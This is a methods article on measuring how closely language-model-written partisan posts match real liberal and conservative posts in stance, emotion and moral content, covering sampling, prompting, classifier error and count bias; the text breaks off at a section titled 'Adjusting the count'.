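# Comparing the stance, emotion and moral content of model text with real partisan discourse: how to choose a distance measure

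## What is compared when model text is tested against partisan discourse

To test how well a language model can represent a political side, researchers often ask it to write posts as that side would, then compare them with posts on the same topic by real liberals or real conservatives, in the American sense of both words. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next. Because it learns from an enormous body of writing by people of every political persuasion, one model can produce both a liberal's post about mask mandates and a conservative's. The researchers label every post, whether from the model or a real person, for its position, emotions and moral content. They then count the labels in each group and calculate a distance between the two sets of counts.

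### Why researchers run the test

One reason to compare model text with partisan discourse is to learn whose views a model reproduces. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which model-written messages shifted people's political attitudes and candidate preferences, so a political lean in model text could matter outside the laboratory. Tone may matter too. Zihao He, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argued in *Not Feeling It* (USC Viterbi, 2024) that a model's emotional bias could affect which comments it flags or suppresses when moderating a discussion.

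The other reason is to learn whether a model can stand in for partisans in research. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, named this practice "silicon sampling". For each person in a real survey, they wrote a short first-person backstory that included details such as race, age, income and party. They gave it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and asked for four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Then 2,873 people judged 7,675 word lists, some from humans and some from GPT-3. The judges could not tell the two apart, and took 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human work.

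A test based on four words is easy to pass, and later evidence is mixed. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had a model replace the emotive words in headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel, and showed them to 179 Republicans. The softer wording did not change how much these readers trusted the headlines. Six OpenAI models, each answering as Republicans with matching profiles, all showed an effect, so a study using only simulated readers would have reported a false result. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from a newer model, GPT 5.4, still diverge meaningfully from human ones, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies with mixed results.

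Model text and real partisan discourse need to be compared as collections, because some differences don't show in individual posts. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), GPT-4 wrote comments as if it were a user of the Trump and Clinton forums on Reddit in 2016. The comments looked real, but when the researchers turned every comment into a list of numbers that places similar texts near one another, the real and generated ones fell into clearly separate regions. The mismatch is starker in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), where a model correctly described a 70–30 split between two answers but gave the same answer 200 times out of 200 when asked for one at a time. Each of those answers is plausible on its own, so the fault is visible only when they are counted.

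### Stance, emotions and moral foundations

Stance is whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards a named target, and each text gets one value. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) count a tweet as opposing Donald Trump because it calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate, although it never names Trump. Changing the target can reverse the label of the same text. For example, a tweet defending the rights of pregnant women supports the target "legalization of abortion" but opposes the target "pro-life movement".

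Neutral stance is hard to interpret. Annotators working for Mohammad and colleagues found evidence of neutrality in fewer than 1% of cases. Much more often, a tweet gave no clue about stance, and the researchers merged the two situations into one class, "neither". A large neutral count may therefore mean that people were talking about something else.

Stance also differs from sentiment, the general positive or negative tone of a text. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which has a negative tone but supports the policy.

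Emotion categories are finer than tone, and there is no single agreed list. A widely used collection of tweets from a 2018 research competition called SemEval has eleven: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, love, optimism, pessimism, sadness, surprise and trust. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) describes both this collection and GoEmotions, a set of some 58,000 Reddit comments with 27 emotions and a neutral category. Emotion can distinguish posts that share the same stance. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two posts in favour of masks, one expressing pride and love, the other heartbreak over lives lost.

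Moral foundations come from a theory in psychology which holds that people's moral judgements rest on a small set of basic concerns. The usual version has five, each a pair of a virtue and its violation:

- care/harm: concern about suffering;
- fairness/cheating: concern about people who take more than their due;
- loyalty/betrayal: concern for one's own group;
- authority/subversion: respect for authority and tradition;
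- purity/degradation: concern about contamination, bodily or spiritual.

Researchers who label the virtue and vice in each moral foundation separately have ten labels instead of five. The foundations matter here because liberals and conservatives draw on them differently. Among ordinary American Twitter users, liberals have voiced concerns about fairness more often, while conservatives have more often voiced concerns about loyalty, authority and purity. But in tweets by members of Congress, liberals used the language of loyalty and purity more than conservatives did.

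### From one post to a distribution

Here is an invented post, with mask mandates as the target:

> Keep the mask mandate. I'm scared for my grandmother, and furious at the people who leave the rest of us to do their share.

Its stance is support. It carries two emotions, fear and anger, and two moral foundations, care/harm (the grandmother) and fairness/cheating (the people who shirk).

The stance labels are mutually exclusive, so a post labelled as supporting the mandate cannot also be labelled as opposing it. Emotions and foundations are multi-label, so one text may carry none, one or several. It is not unusual for a text to carry two, as the invented post does. *Seq2Emo for Multi-label Emotion Classification Based on Latent Variable Chains Transformation* (2019) counts more than one emotion in 86.1% of the SemEval tweets but in only 5.6% of another collection, so the amount of overlap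 depends heavily on who assembled the data and how. *SpanEmo* (2021) reports that 14.36% of the English SemEval tweets have exactly one emotion, 40.55% have two and 30.92% have three.

This matters as soon as anyone starts to count. The prevalence of a label is the fraction of texts in a corpus (a collection of texts) that carry it. Suppose that 100 posts include 70 that support the mandate, 20 that oppose it and 10 that are neutral. The prevalences are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and they sum to one because every post landed in exactly one class. Now suppose that the same 100 posts yield these emotions:

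| Emotion | Posts carrying it | Prevalence | Normalised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Fear | 40 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Joy | 20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Total | 120 labels | 1.20 | 1.00 |

The prevalences sum to 1.20, since some posts count more than once. (In the SemEval tweets the groups with one, two and three emotions are enough to push the sum to about 1.9.) Many distance formulas expect numbers that sum to one, and the common remedy is to divide each prevalence by their total. The results are normalised shares. If *nᵢ* posts out of *N* carry label *i*, then

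prevalence of *i* = *nᵢ* / *N*

normalised share of *i* = (*nᵢ* / *N*) / (Σ *nⱼ* / *N*) = *nᵢ* / Σ *nⱼ*

where the sum runs over all the labels. He, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, use both quantities, and it is easy to read one as the other. Anger's share of 0.50 does not mean that half the posts are angry; 60 of the 100 are. It means that half of all the emotion labels are anger labels. *N*, the number of posts, has dropped out of the second formula altogether. For stance the two quantities coincide, because the total is already one.

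### The procedure in five steps

1. Collect. The researchers gather posts by real liberals and real conservatives on a topic and have the model write posts on the same topic. Usually they steer it, which means telling it in the prompt to write from a liberal or a conservative viewpoint.
2. Label. Human annotators or a classifier, a program that assigns labels to text, give every post in both piles its stance, emotions and moral foundations.
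3. Represent. The labels become a list of numbers for each pile. With stance this is a distribution over three values. With emotions and foundations somebody has to choose between prevalences, normalised shares and other summaries.
4. Measure. A formula turns the two lists into a distance, which is zero when the lists are identical.
5. Judge. A distance of 0.1 is neither large nor small until there is something to hold it against. One yardstick is the noise floor, the distance expected between two random samples from the same source. Another is the partisan baseline, the distance between real liberal and real conservative posts on the topic.

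A poor choice at one step can go unnoticed in all the later ones. If the classifier misses sarcasm, for example, the distance will look just as precise.

### How the test differs from giving a model a survey

An older version of the test compares answers to multiple-choice questions rather than free text. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one. They compared the results with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, including Democrats and Republicans. On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

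Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the idea to other countries with 2,556 questions. Asking their model how someone from a particular country would respond changed its answers, sometimes too much. For Russia, the model assigned a 73.9% probability to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which only about 31% of Russians hold. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) applies the same method, using the Pew-based questions to compare models with Democrats and Republicans.

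Surveys make comparison easier because the model and the respondents choose from the same options, so nobody has to infer a position from prose. The options are also mutually exclusive, so the answers form a distribution without further processing. But Santurkar and colleagues described it as an open question whether a model's survey answers predict how it writes, and later work gives reason to doubt that they do.

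In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave two models the 62 propositions of an online political questionnaire, first as multiple choice and then as a request for a piece of writing, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. Between the first format and the second, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, so the change looks more like an effect of the format than random variation.

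Newer models have, at best, narrowed the gap between multiple-choice and free-text results. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, found a correlation of 0.58 between the multiple-choice and free-text scores of seven models, with both scores on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of matched cases. Osman and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B for its stance on politicians' posts using multiple-choice questions, a reply to the politician and a comment on the quoted post. Even after they excluded posts for which the multiple-choice answers conflicted, all three methods gave the same stance in only 714 of 1,460 cases. Results also vary between kinds of free text. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred models' values from short and long answers. They found weak correlations between the two, and also between long answers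 that differed only in how many arguments they had to contain.

Some of this disagreement comes from the measurement rather than a change of position. Annotators working with Osman and colleagues assessed 90 responses from 30 of the conflicting cases. In 22 responses, the model agreed or disagreed only weakly or with qualifications. A labeller may mark such an answer as neutral, while a multiple-choice question can turn it into plain support. Ten responses missed the post's main claim, and nine cited a lack of context. Five were refusals, all to multiple-choice questions. The program that labelled the free text made outright mistakes in three.

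Polls and collections of posts also represent different people. A poll reaches people who never post about politics, and pollsters weight the answers to make up for those they missed. A collection of posts includes only people who chose to speak, and frequent posters appear many times. A poll answer also records a position without the fear or anger that came with it. So a model could match Republicans' poll answers on masks and still write about masks in a tone that few Republicans use.

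Both versions of the test produce a number that depends on the formula used. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, examined two measures that researchers commonly use to compare models' survey answers with people's, mean-squared distance and KL divergence, and found only a weak correlation between them. A model may therefore look close to the public on one and distant on the other. Choosing a measure is harder for emotions and moral foundations, which, unlike survey answers, do not arrive as distributions. The remaining questions are which distance suits each representation of the labels and what its value means.

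## Collecting the partisan text and generating the model text

A distance between two collections of posts reflects every difference between them, including those unrelated to party. If the real posts are Reddit replies from 2021 and the model wrote standalone tweets, some of the distance comes from that mismatch. What the distance means therefore depends on whom researchers count as a conservative, which posts they treat as being about masks, and what they ask the model to write. They make these decisions before they label anything.

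### Assigning users to a side

Few people state their party on social media, so researchers usually infer it from behaviour, such as the news people share. *Perils and Challenges of Social Media and Election Manipulation Analysis* (2019) took lists of liberal and conservative outlets from organisations that rate the leanings of news sites. It counted Twitter users as liberal if more of their tweets linked to liberal outlets than to conservative ones, and dropped anyone with a tie. It then spread these labels to the remaining users through a network of who retweeted whom. *Who Falls for Online Political Manipulation?* (2018) used the same rule with 249 liberal and 212 conservative outlets. He et al. also used shared links to sort the COVID-19 and abortion tweets that they compared with the output of 36 models.

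Shared links can misrepresent a user's politics, since some people share an article to attack it. *Partisan Sharing* (2014) found that liberals and conservatives on Facebook favoured different outlets for political news, but that both shared soft news, such as arts and entertainment, from liberal ones. Unless researchers count only political stories, they could mistake a conservative who mostly shares film reviews for a liberal. *Analyzing User Ideologies and Shared News During the 2019 Argentinian Elections* (2023) concluded that the outlet may not reveal a user's ideology at all, because users picked stories that suited their side from outlets of various leanings.

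Another method scores users by the accounts they follow. *Understanding Political Polarization via Jointly Modeling Users, Connections and Multimodal Contents* (2022) started from about 400 left-leaning and 400 right-leaning accounts of politicians, journalists and news media, counted how many of each a user followed, and scored only users who followed at least five. This method includes people who never share a link, but it leaves out those with a passing interest in politics, who may well write in a calmer tone.

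Elected politicians' party is public, so it doesn't have to be inferred. In an earlier study, He and colleagues used 2,050 tweets by members of Congress alongside tweets by ordinary users. But politicians don't write like their voters. As the previous section noted, the partisan pattern for loyalty and purity language even reverses between the two groups.

Some researchers infer a writer's side from the wording of their posts. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, scored comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, by how closely their phrases matched those of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. "Death tax", for instance, is a more Republican phrase than "estate tax". This method suits a study of how partisan the language is, but it is circular here because it uses language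 to define the groups whose language is being compared. Conservatives who don't write like typical conservatives would drop out of the conservative group, and the two sides would look further apart than they are.

Random mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose that 60% of conservatives' posts and 40% of liberals' posts are angry, but a tenth of the posts in each group belong to the other side. The measured rates become 58% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. The partisan baseline shrinks too, so a model's distance from either side looks larger by comparison.

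### When a few users write most of the posts

A few people can dominate a collection. Suppose one user wrote 300 of 1,000 conservative posts and 100 others wrote seven each. If 90% of the first user's posts and 40% of the others' are angry, then 55% of the posts in the full collection are angry. Limiting each user to seven posts lowers this to 40%.

Both figures are correct. The first describes what a reader of the forum would see, while the second is closer to what a typical conservative user writes. Text from a model asked to write "as a conservative" is probably better compared with the second.

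Researchers limit the influence of heavy users in several ways. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026) removed the most frequent 1% of English-language repliers and 5% of German ones, which left at most 21 replies per person in English and 24 in German. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) drew exactly 20 replies from each user. Wang and colleagues kept every comment but repeated their analysis with commenters rather than comments as the unit. The unit matters in their data because politically neutral commenters are 59.4% of the total but wrote only 17.9% of the comments.

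### Assigning posts to topics

Topic has to match too, because people who discuss different things will differ in emotion whatever their politics. He and colleagues collected keywords for each issue from Wikipedia and assigned a tweet to an issue if it contained one of that issue's keywords. GPT-4 then grouped the keywords into narrower topics, so that "mask mandates and policies" was separate from "mask health concerns". The researchers excluded retweets and quotations, and used only topics with at least 1,000 tweets from each side.

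Keywords can favour one side. He et al. list 2,054,856 liberal tweets and 71,246 conservative ones under "abortion rights and access", a ratio of about 29 to 1. Under "fetal rights debate in abortion", conservative tweets outnumber liberal ones. A conservative who mentions abortion rights in a tweet may well be arguing against people who use that phrase, rather than stating their own beliefs.

One tweet can also fall under several topics. Two of the abortion topics, one on adoption and one on alternatives to abortion, each have 183,936 liberal tweets and 51,125 conservative ones, so they almost certainly contain the same tweets. These tweets count twice in the study's overall score, which averages across topics with equal weight.

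Further filtering can change what a collection represents. Osman and colleagues began with 108,125 posts by politicians and removed reposts, very short posts, greetings, and posts with links or mentions of other users. A classifier also discarded uncontroversial posts, leaving 30,226. They then grouped each political bloc's posts into 100 clusters by meaning and kept one post from each. This works well for their purpose of showing a model varied posts and asking for its stance. It would be a mistake when comparing distributions, because a theme that politicians raised 500 times would count no more than one they raised twice.

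### Prompting the model

He and colleagues used both default prompts, which give a topic but mention no party, and steered prompts, which ask the model to take a side. The default prompts show which side the model resembles on its own, and the steered prompts show how well it can imitate a side.

Small changes in wording can alter the output, so the researchers wrote ten versions of each prompt and drew from them at random, for 2,000 generations per topic. Some steered versions said "liberal" or "conservative" and others "Democrat" or "Republican". Several asked for a tweet that reflected the side's values, ideals or principles. This encourages the model to state what the party stands for, whereas many posts by real partisans are complaints about the other side. Reporting the results separately for each wording would show how much this matters.

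The right prompt depends on the type of model. A base model has learned only to continue text, so the prompt has to be an opening such as "Here's a tweet regarding", followed by the topic. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and give answers that people prefer. He and colleagues could hardly steer the base models, though they said their prompts might be the reason. Instruction tuning has a drawback too. In multiple-choice tests by Osman and colleagues, it raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen.

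### Temperature, refusals and repeated outputs

The temperature, *T*, is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. It adjusts the probability *pᵢ* of each possible next word:

new probability of word *i* = *pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*)

Suppose that the choice is between "worried", with a probability of 0.70, and "furious", with 0.30. At a temperature of 1 these stay as they are. At 0.9, "worried" rises to 0.72, and at 0.5 it rises to 0.84. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always writes "worried". A low temperature can therefore make a model look emotionally uniform when a different setting would have produced more variety. Published studies differ a good deal:

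| Study | What the model wrote | Temperature | Amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Standalone tweets | 0.9 | 2,000 per topic |
| Pagan and colleagues | One-sentence replies | 0.8 | 20 per user |
| Münker and colleagues | Replies of up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) | 0.6 | 1,000 per language |
| Osman and colleagues | Replies to and comments on politicians' posts | 0 | One of each per post |

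The number of generations matters because small samples inflate the distance, as a later section explains.

Researchers should decide in advance how to handle refusals. Suppose a model declines 15% of requests for conservative posts and 2% of requests for liberal ones. A classifier would probably label the refusals as neutral and unemotional, making the model's conservative posts seem calmer than they are. If the refusals are excluded, the distance describes only the posts the model wrote. The clearest course is to exclude them and report each side's refusal rate next to the distance.

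Near-duplicates are harder to handle. If a model writes almost the same tweet 300 times out of 2,000, deleting the copies would make its output look more varied than it is. But 2,000 generations with heavy repetition carry less information than 2,000 independent ones, so the measured distance is less certain. Researchers can calculate the distance with and without the copies.

### Mismatches that look like partisan differences

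Differences in length can distort the comparison between model posts and partisan posts. If each sentence in a post has a 20% chance of expressing anger, independently of the others, then 20% of one-sentence posts will contain some anger, but so will 49% of three-sentence posts. A model that writes longer posts will therefore seem to express more anger, and more of every other emotion. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) scored Reddit messages for qualities such as support and conflict, and gave longer messages less weight to offset this effect.

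The tuning text and the comparison text can unintentionally cover different dates. In their earlier study, He and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a model on partisan tweets from January 2019 to early April 2020, then compared its output with tweets about COVID-19 that ran to November 2021. The tuning tweets predated the vaccination campaign, so a poor match on vaccines could result from the difference in dates rather than a failure to learn partisan attitudes.

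The same study shows how a topic's wording can differ between selecting tweets, prompting the model and labelling stance. It selected human tweets using keywords about education, but its prompt asked about "school closures during COVID-19". For the origins of the virus, the prompt named only "COVID-19 origins", while the stance labels recorded support for the claim that the virus leaked from a laboratory. A sensible model-written post about origins that never mentioned a laboratory would count as neutral.

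The features that distinguish model text from human text also vary by platform. Pagan and colleagues found that hashtags and emojis helped on X, while word count and word length mattered more on Reddit. Replies also differ from original posts because they respond to somebody. Wang and colleagues found that comments with signs of AI help tended to move towards the stance of whatever they answered. A model's replies to liberal posts may therefore look more liberal than its standalone posts.

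### How model posts differ from human ones

Even with all of this matched, model text has a recognisable style. Pagan and colleagues tested nine openly available models, most of them small, on replies from X, Bluesky and the r/politics forum. They gave each model a description of the user to imitate, then trained a classifier to tell its replies from real ones. The classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform, compared with 50% for guessing. It was still right 70–80% of the time after the researchers had tried to make the text more human. Base models were generally harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones, and a much larger model was no harder to detect than the small ones.

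Tone accounts for much of the difference. Toxicity was among the most useful clues on all three platforms, and it became more important on X and Reddit after the improvements. Münker and colleagues compared 1,000 real replies in each of two languages with replies from Qwen3 8B, a small Chinese model, and found significantly more positive emotion in the model's replies. Yet their summary measure of topic, emotion and sentiment gave a similarity of 0.97 out of 1 in both languages, so the difference was clear only when they looked at the emotions separately.

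Models can be too toxic as well as too mild. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that nearly all models given examples of a user's past tweets tended to be more toxic than that user usually was. Evidence on variety is also mixed. He and colleagues found that model tweets concentrated on fewer emotions than human ones, while Münker and colleagues found the model's replies more diverse in topic. More diverse replies may have drifted off the subject, so it is worth checking that the model stayed on it.

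In tests by Pagan and colleagues, describing a user to the model did little to make its text more human. Ten examples of the user's own replies helped more, cutting the classifier's accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, and related past posts cut it by a further 2 to 10. But the best settings also moved the replies further in meaning from what the user had said. Examples also change what is being tested, because a model given ten angry conservative posts may copy their anger instead of producing what it associates with the word "conservative".

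Reading a few outputs is a weak check on model text. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) showed people real and generated Reddit conversations and concluded that models can write realistic discussions. Differences in tone between human and model text also matter at the labelling stage, because a classifier trained on human posts may behave differently on model text.

### Human posts written with AI help

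Collections of "human" posts written since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may include some that a model wrote. This usually makes the model's text seem closer to real discourse than it is. For example, if 60% of real posts and 30% of the model's posts are angry, but a tenth of the human collection is similar model text, the measured human rate is 57% and the gap falls from 30 percentage points to 27.

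The share of such posts varies by community and over time. La Cava and colleagues used a conservative method to search for machine-written text in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. They tested only comments of at least 250 tokens, about a quarter of the total. Among these, the machine-written share peaked at 1.28% in r/politics, in September 2023, and at 8.46% in a forum for teenagers.

More recent figures are higher. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* describes about a million posts that users of a browser extension saw over two months. Among posts over 250 words, roughly a third on X and about a tenth on Reddit were AI-generated. The data come from people who chose to install a tool made by Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, so they are not a random sample. Replies seem to contain much less AI text. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the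 undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that 98% of Reddit replies in the same data were human-written.

Politicians' accounts also contain AI-generated text. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected material from the campaigns of 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025. Pangram's detector flagged 8.2% of the text samples from X. Republicans scored 0.003 higher than Democrats on the study's 0-to-1 scale of AI use, so AI use should not distort a comparison between the parties by much. It could still make both parties' text more similar to a model's.

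AI may even have changed how people write on their own. Wang and colleagues compared r/politics comments from the months around ChatGPT's release with those from the same months a year earlier. Comments became more partisan and less toxic, with no notable change in emotion. Hostility fell even in comments that they classified as human-written. These changes are very small, and comparing two winters cannot fully separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events in American politics.

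A detector is not enough to remove model-written posts from the data, because detectors work worst on short posts. The one in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) needed at least 200 characters and missed most modern models in comments. Detectors also flag some people's posts more often than others'. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an older detector on 59,947 Reddit posts and found that it flagged 1.9% of posts by probably autistic users, compared with 1.5% of the rest. Deleting every flagged post could therefore remove posts by real people with an unusual style.

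Posts from before November 2022 avoid most of the problem, but they may be a poor match for a newer model that writes about later events. A reasonable compromise is to make the main comparison with older posts, name the period in the prompt, and repeat the analysis with recent posts.

### Checks before labelling

1. Test the party labels against outside evidence. *Engaging Politically Diverse Audiences on Social Media* (2021) compared the share of users it had classed as right-leaning in each state with the Republican share of the vote there.
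2. Count the authors on each side and the posts by the ten most active. If they wrote a large part of the collection, set a limit per person.
3. Read about 100 posts per topic from each side and from the model, note how many are off the subject, and look for posts that appear under more than one topic.
4. Compare the human and model posts for length, dates, links, hashtags and the proportion of replies. Where they differ, change the prompt or select human posts that match.
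5. For each side and each prompt wording, count refusals, near-duplicates and posts that stop mid-sentence because they reached the length limit.
6. Train a simple classifier to separate human from model posts, and see which features it uses. If hashtags or length give the model away, fix them and generate the text again.
7. Run an AI detector on the human posts and on similar posts from before 2022. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used early web pages in this way to estimate how often detectors raise false alarms. If a detector flags 2% of the old posts and 5% of the new ones, only about three points of that 5% are likely to be AI-written text, plus whatever the detector missed.

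## Labelling stance, emotion and moral content, and correcting for classifier error

A large corpus has too many posts for people to read, so He and colleagues labelled theirs with two classifiers, SpanEmo for emotions and DAMF for moral foundations. Other researchers prompt a language model instead, particularly for stance. All of these tools make mistakes. The distance depends on how many posts carry each label, so the mistakes matter mainly if they change that number.

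Precision is the share of a classifier's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the true labels that it finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1. Micro-F1 pools all the labels, so the common ones dominate. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each label, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

### Emotion classifiers

SpanEmo builds on BERT, a 2018 language model for analysing text. The classifier takes a tweet and the names of eleven emotions as input, and scores each name. Training penalises it for pairing emotions that don't belong together. On the English SemEval tweets, *SpanEmo* reports a micro-F1 of 0.713 and a macro-F1 of 0.578, compared with 0.695 and 0.520 for BERT without the emotion names.

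He et al. also cite a check on some of their abortion tweets, in which SpanEmo's average accuracy was above 0.9. But a classifier can have high accuracy even if it misses a rare emotion entirely. If 5% of tweets express trust, a classifier that counts none of them is still 95% accurate on that label.

By late 2026, general-purpose systems could label emotions about as well as specially trained classifiers. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these systems on social media posts in five languages, giving them instructions but no training examples. The best three, which included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, averaged about 0.01 macro-F1 below a classifier trained on the same dataset. They beat classifiers trained on a different dataset by 0.08 to 0.15, which is the fairer comparison for anyone who uses SpanEmo without retraining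 it. However, the test covered only four emotions and excluded texts that expressed more than one of them.

Multi-label results are also close. In *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B reached a macro-F1 of 0.70 without training, and its F1 was 0.05 below that of a trained BERT. A trained classifier in *Team A at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025) scored 0.734 on English texts. Neither score can be compared with SpanEmo's, because the texts and the lists of emotions differ.

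These scores measure agreement with readers, who may not perceive what the writer felt. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' labels with 251 emotions that Reddit users had used to describe their own feelings, and found that the models still struggled to match them. Readers' judgments are probably the right ones to use for comparing tone, since a model-written post comes with no self-report.

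### Moral-foundation classifiers

DAMF, which Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023) present in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, also builds on BERT. It is designed to learn from several hand-labelled datasets that differ in topic and style. One component predicts which dataset a text came from, and training adjusts BERT to make that prediction fail, so that BERT keeps the features the datasets share. Training also gives extra weight to texts with rare labels, because the classifier could otherwise do well while almost never assigning those labels.

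The weighting has a large effect on the counts. Guo and colleagues trained DAMF on COVID-19 tweets alone and tested it on 370 tweets by members of Congress. Without the weighting, recall was zero for six of the ten moral labels. With it, recall for authority rose to 0.97, but precision was only 0.12. Annotators had found authority in 36 of the tweets (about 10%). At that recall and precision, DAMF would have labelled about 290 (nearly 80%) as containing it.

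That is an extreme case, and more varied training data helped. The version that He and colleagues used was trained on four datasets, which included tweets on both of their issues. They cite an F1 of 0.71 on a sample of their COVID-19 tweets. When Guo and colleagues tested DAMF on datasets it had not been trained on, F1 ranged from 0.18 to 0.61.

Unfamiliar text remains difficult for newer tools. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, trained a classifier called CHARM, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They compared it with MoVa, a method that prompts a language model without training it:

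| Texts | CHARM (F1) | MoVa (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, from a collection used to train CHARM | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Reddit comments, from a collection used to train CHARM | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Five collections new to CHARM | 0.38–0.67 | 0.36–0.69 |

Training gave CHARM a clear advantage on familiar kinds of text and almost none elsewhere.

The error rate also depends on how annotators' judgements are combined into a true label. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) counted a tweet as expressing loyalty if any annotator had marked it, and found that Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, missed 67.6% of the loyalty tweets. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) later tested the same model on the same collection, but estimated the true labels statistically, giving more reliable annotators more influence. The model then missed only 20.1% of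 the loyalty tweets. Prompt wording may explain part of the change, but most of it probably comes from the different definition of a true label.

### Prompting a language model for stance

A typical stance prompt names the target, gives the post and asks the model to choose favour, against or none. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, tried this on four sets of tweets. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had a macro-F1 between 0.45 and 0.65. Adding a short description of the target raised macro-F1 by about 0.05 on two of the sets and made little difference on one about company mergers.

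Neutral posts cause many of the errors in stance labelling. In *PolitiSky24* (2025), the best model labelled Bluesky users' stances on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris with 81.2% accuracy overall, but only 66.8% when the correct label was "neither".

Some changes to the prompt push the labels in one direction. When Beck and colleagues added other tweets by the same user, most of the new mistakes were labels of "favour" or "against". Asking the model to review its own answer moved labels towards neutral on their German tweets. The effect of adding a user's other tweets matters for a comparison with model text, because generated posts have no posting history. If researchers supply the history for the human posts only, the humans will seem more opinionated than they are. Both corpora therefore need the same prompt with the same kinds of information.

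### Why counting labels gives the wrong prevalence

The obvious way to estimate prevalence, called classify and count, is to label every post with the classifier and count the labels. Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, explains why this gives inaccurate estimates. A classifier's accuracy depends on the sum of its false positives (labels it wrongly assigned) and false negatives (labels it missed), but the error in the count depends on the difference between them, because a false positive cancels out a false negative.

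Suppose that 300 of 1,000 posts are angry, and two classifiers label them:

| Classifier | False negatives | False positives | Accuracy | Posts counted as angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 80% | 300 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 90% | 380 |

Classifier B makes half as many mistakes, but only A gets the count right.

F1 hides the problem too. The number of correct labels equals recall times the true count, and also precision times the classifier's count, so

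classifier's count / true count = recall / precision

A classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72, and its count of positive texts is a third too low. With the two values swapped, F1 is still 0.72, but the count is half too high.

A classifier can overcount one label and undercount another in the same corpus. When tweets were given a label if at least one annotator chose it, Claude Sonnet 4 had a recall of 0.324 and a precision of 0.627 for loyalty, so its count would be about half the true number. For care, the figures were 0.746 and 0.606, which gives a count 23% too high. Conservative Twitter users voice loyalty concerns more often than liberals do, so the undercount could hide a real partisan difference.

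Even classifier A gets the count right only because its errors happen to balance. It finds two thirds of the angry posts and wrongly flags one in seven of the others. In a corpus where only 100 of 1,000 posts are angry, it would find about 67 of them and wrongly flag about 129 others, for a total of about 196, nearly double the true count. A classifier whose errors balance on human posts may therefore overcount anger in a model's posts if fewer of them are angry.

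### Adjusting the count

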